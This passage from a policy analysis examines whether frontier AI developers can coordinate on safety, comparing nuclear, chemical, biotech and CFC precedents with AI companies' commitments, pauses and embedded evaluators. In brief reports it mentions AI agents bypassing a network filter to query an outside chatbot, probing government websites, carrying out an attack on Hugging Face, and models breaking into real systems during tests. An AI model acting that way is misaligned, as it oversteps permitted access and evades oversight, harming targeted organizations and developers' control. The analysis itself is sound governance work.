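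The small number of leading companies seems to favor coordination. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate progress. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, use the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why small numbers help. Each member of a large group can leave the effort to others, but in a small group one large member may gain so much from the common good that it will contribute more than its share and tolerate some free riders. However, the number is small only if Chinese developers are left out. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development, which makes it hard to imagine Chinese companies joining.

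The prospects for a later handover to public authority are fairly good. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) expected that self-regulation might build the infrastructure for formal rules, though it would probably be insufficient alone. Khan gives the example of the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers already publish, which could give Congress a format to adopt. OpenAI's framework would have federal law replace the states' laws on frontier safety. The danger is that Congress could do that years before federal testing methods exist, leaving a period when neither set of rules would work.

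Industry-led coordination also depends on companies' willingness to bind themselves. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry rather than the firm responsible. This encourages adverse selection, in which bad performers join for cover; moral hazard, in which members sign but do not comply; and free riding, in which firms benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, examines three mechanisms that depend on attestations, which are formal statements that a developer has done what it claims. It rates all three as blocked under pure self-regulation, because an attestation means little without an independent certifier. A consortium could do better by setting up accredited laboratories or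 independent auditors. Embedded evaluators are a step in that direction, but a company can ask them to leave unless a law or contract prevents it.

### The case against, and a reply

Critics doubt this willingness mainly because of money. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, although scientific rivals may. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI developers are under similar pressure from investors. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to Anthropic's planned share listing and the $20 billion that xAI has raised to build more infrastructure.

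Amodei answers that rivals copy careful practices to compete for staff, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He admits that this works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. On that last point, Mowshowitz argues that a company that races to set an example leads others to race as well. If he is right, the same policy spreads good practices but leaves less time to use them.

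A pact among today's leading companies doesn't bind new ones, but rules that apply to every developer at the frontier may keep new companies out. Khan thinks that whether such rules entrench the incumbents depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests, and OpenAI's framework specifies neither.

Another objection concerns whether the companies have the right to decide. Chesterman and Hall accept that voluntary commitments have a role but deny that they can replace public authority, since a few firms cannot define the public interest for everyone else. OpenAI concedes in its framework that no one laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI. A related worry is that a voluntary scheme gives legislators a reason to wait, and so displaces the law it is meant to lead to.

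The best reply is that companies can go first without going alone. Voluntary rules should be compared with what would otherwise apply until a law takes effect, which in many places is very little. In the meantime, companies could test inspection methods and learn which ones work. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* makes a similar case based on aviation and nuclear power, with recommendations for both regulators and industry groups. The reply also works reasonably well against the objection that companies lack a mandate, provided they confine themselves to matters such as admitting inspectors. It is weaker if they start deciding how fast everyone should receive a new technology. It doesn't address the absence of Chinese developers, and it fails if the voluntary scheme delays legislation. Four fields that have faced the same choices show what tends to happen.

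### Asilomar: a pause by scientists

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Nobody had been harmed, but they feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses could escape from a laboratory. Researchers generally observed the halt, and in February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most of the work, with containment matched to each experiment's estimated risk, and to put off the most dangerous kinds.

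Government quickly took over from the scientists. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that built on the Asilomar principles, and laboratories that broke them could lose their federal funding. The scientists could not have imposed that penalty on one another. There were many researchers, but most of them depended on a few public funders, which made the rules easier to enforce, much as having few members does in other agreements.

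Asilomar is the only one of the four cases in which people stopped work before an accident or a law forced them to. But they had very little to sell. Genentech, the first major company to commercialize recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, and the NIH guidelines did not bind private firms that took no federal money. The question of who had the authority to set limits also arose almost immediately. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and it later passed its own ordinance. Congress debated several bills on recombinant DNA in the following years but passed none.

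### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the favorite precedent among supporters of industry action. US utilities founded it in December 1979, after the presidential commission on Three Mile Island recommended such a body. Its inspectors visit each plant, score it from 1 (best) to 4, and pass on the lessons to other operators, usually without naming the plant. The public does not see the results. INPO's 22 members include every organization licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls INPO's process far more intrusive than anything his agency does.

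The utilities accepted this for several reasons. They believed, with some reason, that one more accident could ruin all of them. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts 237 plants ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancelled. They also shared the financial loss, because under the Price-Anderson Act the owners of all reactors contribute if the damages from an accident at any one plant exceed that plant's insurance. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this made the owners one another's insurers, and that an owner outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get coverage.

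The NRC also backed the scheme. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and added that government regulation had reduced economic competition between the utilities. A utility could therefore spend more on safety without losing customers to a rival. It could even gain, since recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and research at MIT in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

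Rees judged INPO highly successful, and Camacho notes that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since INPO was founded. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is unclear from the record how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The model has not spread easily. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Claims Journal (2010) reported that a presidential commission might propose a similar body for offshore drilling, though only in addition to strong federal regulation. Ellis, who once led INPO, used the subtitle of his talk to ask why nuclear self-regulation can't be replicated.

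INPO is now having trouble recruiting new entrants. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing what oversight the NRC would create. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that TerraPower was admitted in July.

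INPO's success has also weakened the case for public inspection. Nieh has defended a plan to reduce NRC inspections at power plants on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture is very strong. So even successful voluntary oversight can displace some of the public oversight it depends on.

### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The chemical industry had a similar scare but set up a much weaker program. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Nash finds that US trade associations adopt environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had about 180 members, made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

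Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as working toward "ongoing reduction" of waste, but did not specify how much reduction was enough. Each company assessed itself once a year and its chief executive signed the result, which nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of King and Lenox's study, published in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements, partly because antitrust rules often limit how far rivals can punish one another.

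King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They studied emissions from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, using the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and participants owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity because the chemicals ranged from methanol to phosgene, a chemical weapon. A pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol.

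They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year. A facility's score was the difference between this estimate and its actual emissions, and a firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by production. This let them compare large companies with small ones and see whether members were catching up with or falling behind other firms in the same line of business.

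Firms were more likely to join if they were larger and better known, depended heavily on chemicals, or polluted more than others in their branch. In the main regressions, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. It was not significant in a second kind of model, which compares each firm with itself over time, so its estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the program did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. They also caution that their models explain only a small part of the variation, and that members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully.

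The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years, but that figure makes Responsible Care look more successful than it was. The decline sped up after 1990 because of firms outside the program, while members improved no faster than before. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributes the general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

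Firms choose whether to join, so this work may be confusing the effect of membership with other differences between members and non-members. A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, corrects for this by using conditions at a firm's other plants to predict whether it joins. For example, local pressure in New Jersey might make a company more likely to join, but it should not directly change what the company's plant in Louisiana emits. The study followed 1,523 firms with 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for plant size, by 7–9%. The average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly a year of progress.

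The association added third-party certification from 2002, after most of the period these studies cover, so their evidence applies only to codes without outside checks. King and Lenox suggest why such codes fail. The companies shared a reputation, and an association can protect that reputation by changing public opinion instead of reducing emissions. Membership then works as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad performers look alike. AI developers that adopted a common standard without outside evaluators would run the same risk.

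### CFC producers: law first, then industry

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and DuPont was the largest. These conditions favored an agreement, and DuPont publicly promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone layer.

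For more than a decade, however, the producers treated the evidence as insufficient. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, and in 1980 producers and users formed an alliance to oppose further regulation. The promise had no agreed test, and only the company that had made it could judge whether its condition had been met. Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down could have the same problem, since a company can sincerely accept a condition and still conclude that it hasn't been met.

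The producers changed their position in 1986, when DuPont and the alliance endorsed international limits. By then scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and American companies feared that Congress or the courts would impose strict rules on them alone. A treaty would bind their European competitors too. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s and to restrict trade with countries that did not join, which discouraged free riding.

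Industry then moved faster than the treaty required. In early March 1988 DuPont's chief executive was still refusing to stop production. Later that month, days after an international scientific panel reported ozone losses over much of the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. DuPont was also developing substitutes, and tighter limits would create a market for them. Governments agreed in 1990 on a full phase-out by 2000 and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. The producers' technical knowledge was very valuable, but they used it only once they expected the law to bind their rivals too.

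### What made these industries start, and what AI has

The table sets the four cases beside AI development.

| Case | Few members? | Shared losses from one failure? | Outside sanction? | Handover to public rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | No, but few funders | Some, since an accident could have brought restrictions on all | Loss of federal funding, from 1976 | Yes, within 16 months |
| INPO | Yes | Yes, in money and reputation | The NRC and insurers | In part, as the NRC relies on INPO for some training oversight |
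| Responsible Care | No, about 180 | Reputation only | None in the years studied | No |
| CFC producers | Yes | Yes, a ban would affect all | National bans, then trade limits under the treaty | Public rules came first |
| Frontier AI developers | Yes in the United States, but Chinese developers are outside | Mostly reputation | Some state law, but little to enforce a pact between companies | Several companies propose it |

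A small membership helped, but the chemical association started without one. In all four cases, people feared an accident, a loss of public trust or a strict law that would affect the whole field. That fear was enough to make them act, but not enough to make their actions effective. An outside authority backed INPO, the NIH guidelines and the CFC phase-out, but not Responsible Care.

The July attack by OpenAI's agents was a warning to AI developers, and Amodei writes that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. The nuclear utilities needed less persuasion because the law would have made them pay part of the cost of one another's accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, but thinks the race for market share still pushes each company to underinvest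 in safety. He proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. Each developer would then pay for the others' failures and have good reason to want the others inspected. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but it fits the nuclear case. He thinks the developers are unlikely to set up such an insurer unless a law requires it.

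The precedents also support common standards much more strongly than limits on pace. INPO never asked utilities to generate less electricity, and its work helped them generate more. Responsible Care left every company free to expand, and the CFC producers accepted limits on output only when governments were about to impose them. The biologists of 1974 were the only group that stopped by mutual consent, and they stopped for about seven months, with hardly any products or investors to lose.

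## What companies have promised and what they have done

AI companies have made safety promises to each other and to governments since 2016, and many can now be checked. Most are about how carefully a company works or what it tells others. Only a few would require a company to stop doing something, and companies have usually been free to rewrite those.

### A promise to stop competing, and two forums

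The most far-reaching promise, and one of the oldest, is in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018. OpenAI wrote that it feared a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

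Keeping this promise would turn two competing teams into one, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model usually lowers the risk of disaster. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival deserves its help and how close that rival is to AGI, and the Charter sets no penalty for ignoring the clause. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions. In June, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda with five guiding principles. None of them repeats the promise, and one is to be prepared to update its positions as it learns more.

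Joint bodies have asked much less of their members. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study and share good practice, and universities and civil society groups later joined them. The partnership publishes guidance that members do not have to follow. The Chinese company Baidu joined in 2018 and left in 2020.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023, is narrower. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on implementing safety frameworks, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Neither body requires its members to slow down.

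### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues, and the White House set up no monitoring or penalties.

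In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it was keeping its promise, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

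The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the best three met two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure fits the scores they describe, because the average would be about 21% even if the other five companies had each met two indicators.

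A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. It may have kept its security measures secret, and the companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of their commitments. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence that the Forum made them more careful, since they are also among the largest developers and have more staff to write safety documents. Membership also helped them earn one of the 30 points, which was awarded for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. That point accounts for about 3 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

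It is also hard to tell from the scores what companies would have done anyway. All 16 report their models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. Some promises were so general that almost any effort counted. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises and a public report within about six months on what each company has done. A company could have raced its competitors and still received a perfect score, because none of the eight commitments limits the pace of development.

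### Seoul and China: when to stop

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, include a form of restraint. The Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were among the 20 eventual signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main duties. Companies must assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. If they cannot keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

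This promise is weaker than it would be if someone else set the threshold. Each company chooses its own threshold, measures its own model and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitments. The signatories also agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would do all this. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, eight of the 20 had not done so by late 2025, including all three Chinese companies.

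*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a closer check from SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management. It scored 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how companies identify, analyze and treat risks and who is responsible for doing so. The criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues accept may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the frameworks are too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do in a given case, or to establish afterward whether it kept its commitment.

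Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes outside reviews to solve this problem, and Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission them. The Seoul summit probably led some companies to write down their plans for the first time. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so it could have prompted at most nine of the 12 frameworks.

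In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, made their own safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and study frontier risks. These resemble the White House commitments more than the Seoul ones because the companies did not promise to stop at a threshold. The companies mainly check their own compliance, and the text specifies no penalty for breaking the commitments.

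Some people in China are interested in changing this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the World Internet Conference (2026) published in November with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, calls for coordinated verification that would let others check, compare and track how companies carry out their safety commitments. The contributors were not speaking for their employers, so their recommendation is not yet an offer from the companies.

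### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Before Seoul, Anthropic had made a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which said it would hold back models that were too dangerous for its existing safeguards. The policy changed in smaller ways first. Anthropic had promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which call for increasingly strong safeguards, by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had capability thresholds for the fourth level and that a 2024 revision had made the original wording outdated.

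The February 2026 revision went much further. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world may become less safe. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

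In the assurance problem, a company that slows down alone gets the worst outcome, so Anthropic's reasoning is coherent. But its old promise was valuable to rivals because they could count on it without having to do anything first. Exceptions like these make each company's restraint depend partly on what the others do, and no company has to be the first to hold back.

The revised policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and has given outside reviewers, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, some non-public material to check them against. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. Outside review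 is a more useful check than a company's approval of its own report, but METR could only disagree in public, not make Anthropic stop.

### Pauses that each company made alone

Between July and September 2026, both companies stopped some of their work without any agreement requiring it. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model had failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company used these failures to design better tests.

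More pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters, on August 7 OpenAI halted internal work on its upcoming GPT-6 Astra model wherever it did not meet stricter controls. The company then stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In late September it announced a broader pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

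Anthropic disclosed on August 31 that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organizations' systems during badly configured tests.

These pauses lost the companies time in a close race, so they are better evidence of restraint than anything the companies had signed. But each company decided alone what to stop and when to resume, and a short pause to fix its own systems is the easiest kind to make without rivals joining. Pausing alone to let alignment research catch up would be harder, because much of the benefit would go to others.

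Earlier promises may have played some part. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, its version of the documents that companies promised at Seoul. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. But the Hugging Face attack had just embarrassed the company, so it is hard to tell how much the framework contributed. Anthropic paused some training about six months after withdrawing its promise to pause, which suggests that its conduct was only loosely connected to the promise.

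### The White House accord

On September 29, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
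- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company corrects what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its opening principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That principle fairly describes the whole accord, which coordinates the kind of controls companies should have but not how fast they develop AI.

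The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring an outside check. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own, which will make the results hard to compare. The auditors' reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them. So far, most of the public evidence of what has followed the accord comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both promised more two weeks before it.

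### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators who would have "employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman matched the pledge, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation. The pledge went well beyond OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), in which outside assessment mainly meant testing models to check claims about their capabilities and safeguards.

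By December, both companies had evaluators, but on very different terms. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes six METR employees with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

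OpenAI announced its program a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR and three other organizations, each with a limited task. The table compares the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with employee-like access | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions |
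| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, over four months | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
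| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Even the broadest of these arrangements gives the public a limited view. In November METR published its first results from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable concern in a race, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgment. They can at least see where evidence is missing, because METR kept the right to disclose this.

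Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, raises a different problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory they do other significant business with.

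OpenAI's program has drawn stronger criticism. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone the company has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, said the company had overpromised by offering employee-like access and wanted to abandon the promise quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

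Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the evaluators' main job in Amodei's plan. This further gap may matter more for coordination, because a rival deciding whether to slow down would need to know whether OpenAI follows them.

The program still goes well beyond what OpenAI allowed before. After the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Now six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and OpenAI cannot demand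 a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a first exercise, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer one with broader access in early 2027.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord. They may well satisfy the accord, which requires only an independent assessment of a company's controls, but they fall short of Altman's pledge. If companies measure themselves against the accord from now on, that joint promise could replace the stronger ones that two of them had made separately.

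### Common tests

OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation, a new body hosted by the Linux Foundation, and hopes it will help settle what outside assessors should check. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards and existing frameworks into practical criteria that third parties can use to assess models, infrastructure and applications. If it succeeds, an assessor in one country could rely on results from another without repeating every test.

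This could remedy the vagueness that Wang et al. and Stelling et al. criticize. It would not oblige anyone to pass the tests, and OpenAI does not mention a limit on pace or a penalty. Appia's specifications are also still to come, so it is too early to credit them with changing anyone's conduct.

### Sharing information and holding back

Companies have found it much easier to share information than to restrain themselves. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, for which both had relaxed some safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found two of OpenAI's reasoning models at least as well aligned as its own, but saw worrying behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models followed the order of priority among instructions but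 did less well against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards.

Developers have also let governments test their models. In November 2024, the US and UK safety institutes released their first joint pre-deployment evaluation of a model. They found that Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Anthropic had agreed to the testing voluntarily, as OpenAI had for its own models.

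In both cases a company learned about flaws it could fix, and it gave up little because it could keep developing at full speed. Sharing a warning hardly sets a company back, even if its rival shares nothing in return, but slowing down alone would put it much further behind. Sharing is harder when the information would help a rival move faster, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence. An agreement on pace would depend on that kind of information, so companies with a good record of exchanging safety tests might not be as open about their rate of progress.

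| Commitment | Main purpose | Who checks | After a breach | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter clause, 2018 | Restraint | OpenAI | Nothing specified | None |
| Partnership on AI, 2016, and Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Information | Other members | Loss of membership at most | Guidance, technical reports and shared warnings |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Standards and information | Nobody appointed | Nothing specified | Uncertain, with the best record among large developers |
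| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Restraint | Anthropic | Nothing specified | Anthropic withdrew it in 2026 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Standards, and restraint at self-chosen thresholds | Mostly the companies | Nothing specified | Up to nine companies with new frameworks |
| Chinese commitments, 2024 | Standards | Mostly the companies | Nothing specified | Uncertain |
| Evaluator pledges, 2026 | Information | Evaluators | Public criticism | METR inside Anthropic, narrower pilots at OpenAI |
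| White House accord, 2026 | Standards | An auditor of the company's choice and its board | Nothing specified | OpenAI links its pilots to it |

The evaluator pledges have probably had the clearest effect on companies' conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised something specific, so journalists, researchers and former employees could see within weeks how far each had delivered. Competition may also have helped, since OpenAI made its pledge in response to Anthropic's. No promise of restraint has as clear a record. The pauses of 2026 followed accidents, and the companies could end them whenever they chose.

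OpenAI is less free to change promises it made to public authorities. When it restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The most important, in the group's view, requires directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. California also sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its embedded assessors, over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control. The state cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents.

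## How developers could slow down together

Developers who want to slow down together have to agree on which activity they limit, what triggers the limit, how long it lasts, what must be true before the activity resumes, and who decides. These terms affect one another. If the parties fix the duration in advance, nobody has to judge whether the danger has passed, but work restarts on the agreed date even if it hasn't. If the pause lasts until a model is safe, somebody has to define "safe", and every party will have a financial stake in the definition.

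Anthropic's waiting period of November 2026 is a very small, single-company example that covers all five. Under the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The trigger is the end of training, the limit ends after two weeks without any further condition, and Anthropic decides which models and which research count.

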